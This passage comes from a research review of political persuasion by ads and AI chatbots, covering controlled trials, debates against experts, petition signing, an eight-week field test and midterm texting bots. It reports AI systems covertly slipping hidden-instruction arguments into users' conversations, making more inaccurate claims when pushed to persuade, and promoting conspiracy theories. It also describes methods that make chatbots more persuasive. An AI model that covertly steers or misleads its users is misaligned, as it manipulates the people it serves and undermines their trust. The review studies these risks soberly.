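The researchers translate this into 2,490 more people persuaded out of every 100,000 who see a well-matched ad. They count ratings that cross the middle of the scale, which may exaggerate a small shift, as in the experiment with Chinese state media. The ratings measure how persuasive people think an ad is, and nobody recorded whether their opinions changed. Simchon and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and actual attitudes or intentions, so the ratings account for about 17% of the variation. Stafford points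 out in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that the gain from matching is far smaller than the ordinary differences between ads.

Warning people that an ad is targeted at them may not reduce its persuasive advantage much. In three studies, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed participants pop-up warnings with personality-matched ads, and the matched ads kept their advantage (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

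### Why the targeting trials disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared its targeted messages with. Simchon and colleagues compared well-matched ads with badly matched ones. In Hackenburg and Margetts's study, correctly tailored messages also did better overall than wrongly tailored ones, although that gap could be due to chance. The generic message did better than both. A campaign that writes one good message for everyone has no mismatch to correct, so Simchon and colleagues may have measured how much a bad match weakens an ad more than how much a good match strengthens it.

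The kind of data behind the targeting also matters. Tappin's model used data on how thousands of people reacted to each ad, whereas GPT-4 had to infer what would appeal to a reader from their age or religion. The Oregon group knew each voter's opinion on abortion and could give them a fact that many didn't know. Such data is expensive because most voters don't answer surveys. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a company selling goods on Facebook can learn from every purchase, but a campaign rarely finds out how anyone voted.

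### How small effects can decide close votes

Alexander Coppock, whose team tested the 2016 ads, said in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) that effects this small could still make the difference between winning and losing. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points in 2016. If an ad campaign there had reached half the voters and moved 0.7% of them from Trump to Hillary Clinton, 0.35% of all voters would have switched and his margin would have shrunk by twice that, 0.70 points, which is not quite enough to change the result. If targeting had made the effect 70% larger, the margin would have shrunk by 1.19 points and Clinton would have won the state.

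If the same campaign had persuaded one voter in 800, which is Kalla and Broockman's best guess, it would have narrowed the gap by only about 0.13 points. The larger figures also depend on the effect lasting until people vote and on Trump's campaign not responding with more ads. If both sides reach the same voters with equally good ads, neither gains, but a side that stopped advertising could lose ground. Because nobody knows in advance which state will be decided by less than a point, a campaign has to pay for small effects in many places where they turn out not to matter.

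## Controlled experiments with persuasive chatbots

Unlike a political ad, a chatbot can ask a voter why she disagrees, answer her objection and try a different argument, and it can do this with thousands of voters at once. Since late 2024, researchers have tested how well chatbots persuade people in studies with more than 100,000 participants, mostly survey experiments with the same design.

Researchers recruit participants through a company such as Prolific, which supplies people who take surveys for pay. Each participant rates how far she agrees with a political statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer randomly assigns her to chat with a language model instructed to argue for one side, or with one that discusses a neutral topic. After a few exchanges she rates the statement again. If the control group, which had the neutral chat, ends at 50 on average and the other group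 at 60, the effect is 10 points.

Nearly everyone assigned to talk to the chatbot does so, so the intent-to-treat effect is almost the same as the effect on people who had the conversation. The two effects are rarely this close in a real campaign.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported three such experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political statements. On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side, and those who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

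Some participants only read a 200-word message written by the same model. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5, which the researchers report as gains of 41% and 52%. The 41% figure may be too low, because the accepted manuscript of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* gives the effect of GPT-4o's message as 6.1 points, and 2.9 is 48% of that. Argyle's smaller trial had found no clear advantage for conversation.

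The table shows how much each change to the chatbot added, in points.

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| A second model picks the best reply (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| A second model picks the best reply (commercial models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
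| Extra training on persuasive conversations (open models) | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Chance could explain the gain from extra training on persuasive conversations. The gain from computing power is a forecast for models ten times larger than those of early 2025, based on a trend across all the models. Among the commercial models alone, size had no reliable effect. The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of text, when its developer shapes how it behaves. That update added more than the 3.2 points the researchers forecast from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

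The second model in the table was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the second model chose one. This raised the effect of an open model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. An operator can therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading company's product or permission.

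Personalisation had little effect. The researchers told the model what the participant thought and why, trained models on other participants' personal details, and used those details to choose replies, but each method added less than 1 point. Hackenburg and Margetts had also found no benefit from tailoring single messages. Participants reveal their own objections during a conversation, so giving the model personal details beforehand may add little.

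### Facts, true and false

Hackenburg's team randomly assigned the model one of eight persuasion strategies. Offering facts and evidence was the most effective. Two strategies did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive: appealing to the person's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens without judging and swaps personal stories.

The team then counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations, a measure they call information density. Strategies that produced more claims changed opinions more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight strategies the estimate is imprecise (the range is 0.05 to 0.99). Most of the other changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them produce more claims.

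An AI fact-checker, whose ratings largely agreed with those of professionals on a sample, judged 81% of the claims accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The update that made GPT-4o more persuasive also cut its share of accurate claims by about 13 percentage points.

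Falsehood itself may not persuade people. The researchers told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A more likely explanation is that a model told to give many facts runs out of good ones.

The team also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot made 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. The listener would hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

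*Language models are persuasive* (Stafford, 2025) concluded from this study and one on elections that it is good that language models are persuasive. That view is easiest to defend when the chatbot is arguing for the truth. The AI Trials Observatory, a regularly updated review by three of the same researchers, pools trials of how AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. Its November 2026 estimate, cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), is that conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 SD on average, across nine trials. The estimate covers only conspiracy beliefs, so it doesn't measure how far a chatbot would move someone's views on taxes or a candidate.

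In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. Across several models that were allowed to lie, chatbots arguing against the theory were not consistently more persuasive than those arguing for it, although they produced large changes of mind more often. People who heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the chatbot as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

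Instructing the chatbot to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. These protections depend on whoever runs the model, so they do not constrain an operator who has an open model and wants to deceive people.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

None of this shows whether a chatbot persuades better than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared them in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, members of the public discussed one of ten UK policy questions by text, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each kind of persuader moved opinion compared with a neutral chat,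 and how much further the AI moved it.

| Persuader | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research; chose the issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |
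| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

A coaching tool let 43 returning debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

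The researchers then held the AI's replies to human length and speed. Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the estimated difference in performance between the AI and the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

The restriction cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by 6 or 7. The number of claims also accounted for 89% of the differences in effect among 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Adjusting for the number of claims left no clear difference between people and AI.

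The experiment shows that the AI needed to write quickly and at length to win. It is weaker evidence that the claims caused its advantage, because the restriction changed the number of words, the waiting time and the number of claims together. Someone who gets 300 words at once may also have less chance to think of a reply. The researchers found that the number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of words did, but they had not randomly varied either one separately.

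If the number of claims does matter, their truth seems to matter less. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with opinion change, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

The contest also suited the AI in some ways. To keep out AI-written replies, the researchers stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text. They also stopped them from typing while they waited for an answer. Canvassers normally work in person, where voters can see and hear them, and all the persuaders were strangers to their audience. The results therefore apply to text messages between strangers, which campaigns send in large numbers, but may not apply to a conversation with a neighbour.

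### Candidates, ads and newer models

Most of these trials concerned policies that participants may never have thought much about, but Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that the American conversations lasted about six minutes. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The smaller American effect fits Broockman and Kalla's finding that voters are harder to move when they already know a lot about a candidate, though the three countries differ in many other ways.

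In all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims. Lin's team also found that the chatbots in the American experiment had a larger effect than video ads had in earlier experiments.

That comparison mixes different samples and years. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested chatbots and an ad in the same experiment. In August 2025 they showed some Americans a 30-to-60-second video in favour of lower, in-state college fees for illegal immigrants. Others discussed the idea with one of four chatbots. The video raised the share who supported the lower fees by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by 20.3.

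The researchers had planned the same comparison for a higher minimum wage, but the video failed to load. They used an earlier study's estimate instead and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants, which lowered it from 9.7 points to 5.9. The chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, which is 7.7 points more than the adjusted estimate but only 3.9 more than the original.

The short video's 13.5-point effect is also a reason for caution about the experimental setting, since Coppock and colleagues found that presidential ads moved voting intentions by 0.7 points in their survey experiments. Part of the gap arises because people hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about college fees. A chatbot's lead over an ad in the same trial is therefore more informative than its raw effect. Even that lead comes from comparing one complete conversation with one complete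 ad, and the conversation takes several times as long.

In a second experiment that November, Chen and colleagues compared Grok 4, which they had tested in August, with newer models from the other three companies. Each model argued against the participant's existing view.

| Model | Overall effect | Plain prompt | Prompt to use facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
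| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in the share of people on the chatbot's side. Claude came first and Grok last on both issues, although the margins of error on the overall figures overlap. The ranking also depends on the instructions, since GPT-5 did better than Claude with a plain prompt.

Telling the model to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues had found that the same prompt worked best on average. Chen's team also had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten tactics. Calls to action, such as suggesting that someone phone a state representative, had the strongest association with how much people's views shifted, while citing sources and numbers had no association.

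That association may reflect reverse causation. A chatbot may be more likely to suggest a phone call to someone it is already persuading, and Chen and colleagues warn that tactics may depend on how receptive a person is. Their result for the prompts is more reliable, because they assigned the prompts at random. Information density is therefore a good explanation for the models that Hackenburg's teams tested, but it may not hold for every model. The election study isn't fully independent support for that explanation, because two of its authors also worked on Hackenburg's 2025 study.

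### From opinions to signatures

Campaigns usually want people to do something. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. After the conversation with a chatbot, those who were willing entered their name and email address on a separate website. The researchers counted only people who finished signing.

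In the first of two experiments, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than people who had talked about something neutral. In the second, which used a new set of strategies, the difference was 19.7 points. Participants also gave about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

The researchers then tested whether the chatbots that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither was distinguishable from zero, but with so few data points, the experiments can't rule out a moderate link. By a standard calculation, the true correlation in the first experiment could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55.

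The prompts provide better evidence. The choice of tactic mattered much less for signatures than for opinions. In the first experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other instructions, but both increased signatures by about the same amount. In the second, the same facts prompt was among the best of the eight strategies at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures, but it still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the tactics.

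Opinions changed mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, while signatures came mostly from participants who did. Supporters don't need to change their minds to sign, only to act, and a chatbot can remind them, show them how and ask for a commitment. A trial that measures only opinions will miss this effect, which may matter more to a campaign trying to turn out its own voters than to one trying to win over the other side's.

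These comparisons use group averages, so they don't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. Signing also took little effort, since participants were already at a screen and the petition was a click away.

In the last of the four contests with human experts, Hackenburg's team measured donations. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised average giving by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. But the canvassers were working outside their usual setting, the doorstep or the street, and giving part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than signing up to a monthly donation.

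### Bias, trust and warnings

In a 2026 study cited by Velez and colleagues, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison found that a chatbot persuades people less when they suspect it of taking sides. *Just the Facts* (2026), which pooled data on 2,594 people, found that chatbot conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs more among participants who trusted AI more. Each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with a further reduction in belief of about 2 points out of 100. Trust was not randomly assigned, and people who trust AI may be easier to persuade for other reasons.

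Because trust and persuasion are linked, warnings can make chatbots less persuasive. Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested short warnings about AI in two studies and found that a brief lesson in how AI persuades people reduces its political influence (*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026)). They also measured whether the warnings lowered trust in AI, because a lesson that makes people distrust every answer could do harm when the chatbot is right.

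The warning probably has to do more than reveal that AI is involved. Hackenburg's team cites research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In Carrella's studies, pop-up warnings also failed to remove the advantage of microtargeted ads. A lesson that explains what the chatbot is doing gives people something to watch for. Similarly, the only warnings that helped against forged comments were those that rebutted the specific arguments.

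### How much of the effect lasts

In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg's team recontacted some participants after a month. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

These effects had mostly faded by a much later follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people who had talked to the debaters, canvassers and chatbots, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. People who had given more to Save the Children after talking to the AI were no more generous than others with a new £1 bonus four and a half months later.

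The two follow-ups used different models and issues, so their results can't be read as a single decay curve. Together they suggest that most of the effect is gone within weeks and that a small part lasts for months. A campaign would therefore gain more from a conversation in the last weeks before a vote than from one months earlier, though Kalla and Broockman found that voters are also hardest to persuade in those last weeks.

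The lasting part of the effect helps answer a common objection to survey experiments, that participants give the answer they think the researcher wants. Few people would still do that ten months later, about a conversation they had probably half forgotten. The researchers had not planned this follow-up in advance, and people who answer a second survey may differ from those who don't, but the result held when the researchers adjusted for differences in who came back.

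### A paid audience and one side of the argument

The trials provide the chatbot with people who will discuss politics with it, and campaigns struggle to find such people. In the contests with human experts, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants had agreed to take part, were being paid and had no video to scroll to instead. The ad trials had the same advantage to a smaller degree, because a 30-second ad needs much less patience. Outside a study, someone has to open the chat, raise the subject or put up with the chatbot raising it, and keep reading through dozens of claims. The people most willing to do that are probably interested in politics already, and their views are harder to change.

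Participants also hear only the chatbot's side and give their opinions a minute later, before a friend, a newspaper or a rival campaign can reply. In the experiment with videos about China's draft law, people who saw one clip from each side behaved like people who had seen neither. Of the chatbot studies, the one by Costello's team came closest to testing what happens after a reply. After a chatbot had made people more inclined to believe a conspiracy theory, a correction reversed the effect. Voters are unlikely to meet a correction as reliable as one from the researchers, but the result shows that a reply can undo the opinions a chatbot produces.

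As with ads, equally good chatbots on both sides might largely cancel out, and the side that got more people to start talking to its chatbot would have the advantage. Velez and colleagues ran an eight-week field experiment in which an everyday assistant slipped arguments into ordinary conversations. The assistant moved opinion about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation of the kind used in these trials.

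## Chatbot persuasion in ordinary use

In the survey experiments on chatbots, researchers assign every participant a political conversation. Velez and colleagues instead gave people an assistant to use for whatever they liked, and secretly instructed it to argue about one economic policy when the chance arose. They were concerned that a company could quietly steer its own users. A clumsy precedent came in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

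### An assistant with a hidden instruction

In the summer of 2026 the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants got a custom-built assistant that could search the web, write code and hold spoken conversations, much like ChatGPT. Those who already used another chatbot could ask it to summarise their preferences and pass the summary on to the new assistant. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use the assistant for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so that they would be familiar with it before it tried to persuade them. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

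The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 participants who had stayed active into three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work
- 1,106 had the unmodified assistant
- 632 had the unmodified assistant and, at the end, one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view

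Under the hidden instruction, the assistant added a sentence or two for or against a basic income when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. It did this at most once per conversation and only where the remark fitted. The researchers chose basic income because most Americans have no settled opinion on it and because it fits naturally into talk about work and money. It is also a policy that AI companies might want to promote, as a response to jobs lost to AI.

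All three groups could earn $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations. In the final survey, 81% of each group answered three questions about basic income, had a short chat and answered the questions again. The chat was about autumn for everyone except the group assigned to the open argument. The researchers could therefore compare covert and open persuasion in one pool of people, using the same questions.

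| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (SD) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month (pp) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The brackets show 95% intervals. The covert effect is statistically significant only under the one-directional test that the researchers registered in advance. They detected no effect in seven weekly surveys during the study, and no sign that one was building up. An effect at the top of the interval for the vote, 3.7 points, would still be enough to decide a close referendum.

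The tenfold gap also depends on timing. Participants gave their views minutes after the open conversation, but some had last seen a covert argument weeks earlier. The researchers dropped a follow-up survey planned for a month later because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the open effect lasted. In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg's team, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the same happened here, the open conversation would have ended up about four times as effective as the covert arguments.

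### Few openings and short arguments

People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, and the assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of them, or roughly two per person. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested questions about the economy to everyone's home screen. These changes raised the share to 60% by the end of the study. The researchers calculate that reaching 60% at the earlier pace would have taken another 11 weeks.

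Other political topics would have given chatbots even fewer chances to persuade users. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on this platform, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. The war in Iran came up in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

But rarity explains only part of the weak result. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives the effect on people who heard the argument because of the instruction (the complier effect), which Velez and colleagues put at 0.068 SD. If lack of exposure had been the only problem, this would be close to the 0.36 SD effect of the open conversation, but it was only about a fifth as large. Limited reach therefore roughly halved the effect, and weak arguments cut what was left by about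 four-fifths.

The arguments may have been weak because they were short. In a conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The AI that beat expert debaters also lost its lead when researchers limited it to human length and speed. The two models behind the assistant could argue the case well enough in a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people, where one open conversation about basic income shifted opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5.

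Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before that survey, the complier effect was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. This comparison isn't randomised, because membership of the group depended on what people chose to talk about.

The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings they would give the assistant to make its arguments. The third of people with the most predicted openings heard 1.87 arguments on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The average effect was so small, though, that the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

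### When the topic is the user's own

An earlier test on the same platform had a different result. In the third week, before the main experiment began, the researchers gave the assistant hidden instructions. For half the participants, it was told to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the other half, to give a balanced account. The researchers then paid participants to discuss social media with it.

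The one-sided assistant shifted opinion by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one. The difference was 0.101 SD after three weeks and 0.03 SD after nine, when it could have been due to chance. The researchers had not registered this test in advance, and it covered a different issue from basic income, so the two results aren't cleanly comparable. Still, a hidden slant had about five times the effect when it shaped the answer to a question people had asked. A company that tilted its answers to users' questions might therefore change more minds than one that covertly introduced a subject of its own.

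### What users noticed

People who used the covert assistant were slightly more suspicious of it than people who used the unmodified assistant were of theirs. They rated it 0.12 SD more biased and were more likely, by 0.13 SD, to feel that it was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it, each by 0.11 SD. These differences only just met the researchers' threshold for significance, and the consent form had told all participants that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them more alert to it.

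Velez and colleagues conclude that trying this would hurt a company commercially, because arguing harder or more often would make the bias easier to spot and drive users away. That seems plausible, but it rests on what people said they would do. Trust in the assistant was the same in both groups, and people with the covert version sent only about 4 fewer messages over the eight weeks, a difference well within chance. Their weekly payment also gave them a reason to keep using it.

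People rated the open chatbot 1.28 SD more biased than the chatbot that talked about autumn, but it still shifted their views by 0.36 SD. A company may lose customers who notice the bias in its chatbot, but those who stay may still be persuaded.

### What the experiment could miss

Several features of the study probably made covert persuasion easier than usual. Basic income is an obscure issue with supporters in both parties, and the researchers expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. They also paid participants to chat, and they put economic topics on the participants' home screens.

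Other features of the study suggest that the effect could be larger in ordinary use. The researchers steered the assistant only through its written instructions, and kept those restrained to avoid suspicion. A company could also slant the sources that the assistant finds in web searches, or train its model to be more persuasive, which added several points to chatbots' effects in the 2025 trials. Ordinary users may have relied on their chatbot for years rather than weeks, and they don't know that anyone is studying them. A company could also tilt its answers on many subjects at once. But the researchers point out that outsiders could detect a broad tilt more easily, by regularly putting the same questions to a chatbot and watching for changes in its answers.

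### How often people talk politics with chatbots

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 US conversations with the Claude app from one week in late September. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting. A broader category covering politics, public policy and social issues made up 5.75%. That category includes research and help with government services. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations.

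The share of people who encounter a topic is larger than the share of conversations about it, because each person has many conversations. If conversations about elections were spread randomly across users, someone who had 100 conversations would have about a 40% chance of at least one about an election. The real figure is probably lower, because people tend to return to the same subjects. On the platform that Velez's team built, a random spread would have exposed nearly nine in ten people to the topic of basic income, but only six in ten encountered it.

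People discuss politics with chatbots more around a vote. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter Free Systems, compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20%. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Election Day in November were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* puts the figure at just over 1% of all use in the weeks before the 2024 election. The 2024 figure includes business use and covers weeks rather than one day, so comparing the two exaggerates the growth.

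Most people who discuss politics with chatbots want information. Free Systems found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in obscure contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his whole ballot with ChatGPT.

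In campaign trials, voters were easiest to persuade in contests like these. Velez's team expects that people who raise politics with a chatbot will be politically engaged and hard to persuade. That may be true for a Senate race, but someone asking about a county judge may be engaged and still have no opinion.

A chatbot that agrees with its users might have a different effect. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that fits how a voter already leans, leaving the voter more confident without having learned much. The basic income experiment could not detect this because its assistant argued against people's existing views.

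Campaigns have noticed that voters are asking chatbots questions. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that recommended campaigns publish clearer material on specific issues to influence chatbots' answers. The study found that chatbots often cited YouTube clips of old interviews.

### Texting bots in the midterms

Most voters never bring up an election with a chatbot, so some campaigns started the conversation by text message. A person usually writes the first text and the AI takes over when someone replies, as a Republican strategist explained in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*. The bots work from material that the campaign has approved and can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them despite calling himself "personally pretty against AI", according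 to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 of them, or about 0.9%, replied, according to the group's count reported in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

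Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that 1.7% of the voters targeted by another campaign replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 targeted voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 conversations of an hour or more.

Companies that sell the bots give higher figures. A partner at one of them, Vector Political, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond. The partner also said the firm had sent 2.5 million messages and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 messages. Both figures could be right if each voter got several messages.

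Voters already get many campaign texts. One woman in Ohio told NPR that she received up to five a day and was "super, super annoyed". A bot can improve the conversation after a voter replies, but it does little to make an unwanted text more welcome. But one seller said in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* that some people reply more readily when they know they are talking to an AI, though the evidence was anecdotal.

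The cost of getting people's attention also limits how much money AI can save a campaign. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. The campaign saves only a quarter to a half, even though the arguments themselves now cost almost nothing.

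### What the midterm results can show

Tadepalli argues that the midterms show that AI persuasion failed outside the laboratory. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans lost badly. If AI messages had changed minds late in the race, the Republicans should have done better than their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

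Much of this evidence concerns AI-generated ads rather than persuasive chatbots. Viewers can ignore an ad and cannot argue with it, and AI may have made ads cheaper to produce without making them more convincing. Spending on these ads is therefore weak evidence of how a long conversation with a chatbot affects a voter.

The election also has no comparison group. Republicans were already defending "imperiled congressional majorities" in April, when Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that they were using AI more than Democrats were. A party in trouble has more reason to try new tools, so its unpopularity could explain both its heavy use of AI and its heavy losses. Republicans might have lost by more without the ads, or by less if they had spent the money on something else.

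The polling error isn't much help either. Polls taken after the ads started would already include part of their effect, and pollsters can misjudge who will turn out. The four-point error is also much larger than the effect texting bots could plausibly have had. Suppose a party texted every voter in a state, 1.7% replied, and the bot moved those people by 21 points, as much as the open conversation moved people in the basic income experiment. About 0.36% of all voters would switch sides, changing the margin by about 0.7 points, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary polling error.

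The same reasoning would lead to the opposite conclusion in Wisconsin, where the candidate with the texting bot won easily. The bot's 10,000 conversations can hardly explain a lopsided statewide result. The midterms do make it unlikely that AI has an effect as extreme as giving an advantage of ten points or more to whichever side spends the most on it. Tadepalli's strongest evidence is the reply rate, because it directly measures how few people a bot gets to talk to.

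Texting a random half of voters and then surveying everyone would be an impractical way for a campaign to test whether its bot persuades. The campaign would be looking for a difference of about 0.36 points, and by a standard calculation it would need around 300,000 survey answers in each half for an 80% chance of detecting it.

A campaign could instead use a placebo, as Kalla and Broockman's canvassing trials did, and have its bot discuss something neutral with a random half of the people who reply. If the bot really moved the other half by 21 points, about 200 survey answers in total would be enough to detect the effect.

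## From effect sizes to manipulation capacity

A texting bot can win over 21 of every 100 people who talk to it and still barely change an election, because so few people reply. Campaigns and governments care about their manipulation capacity, meaning how many people they can move in a chosen direction with a given budget and time, after opponents have pushed back. A rough estimate takes one line:

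people moved = (*A* × *r* × *e* × *s*) − *u*

*A* is the actor's target audience, *r* is the share of that audience who see the message (the reach), and *e* is the effect on those who see it. *s* is the share of the effect that lasts until it matters, for example polling day, and *u* is the number of people opponents win back.

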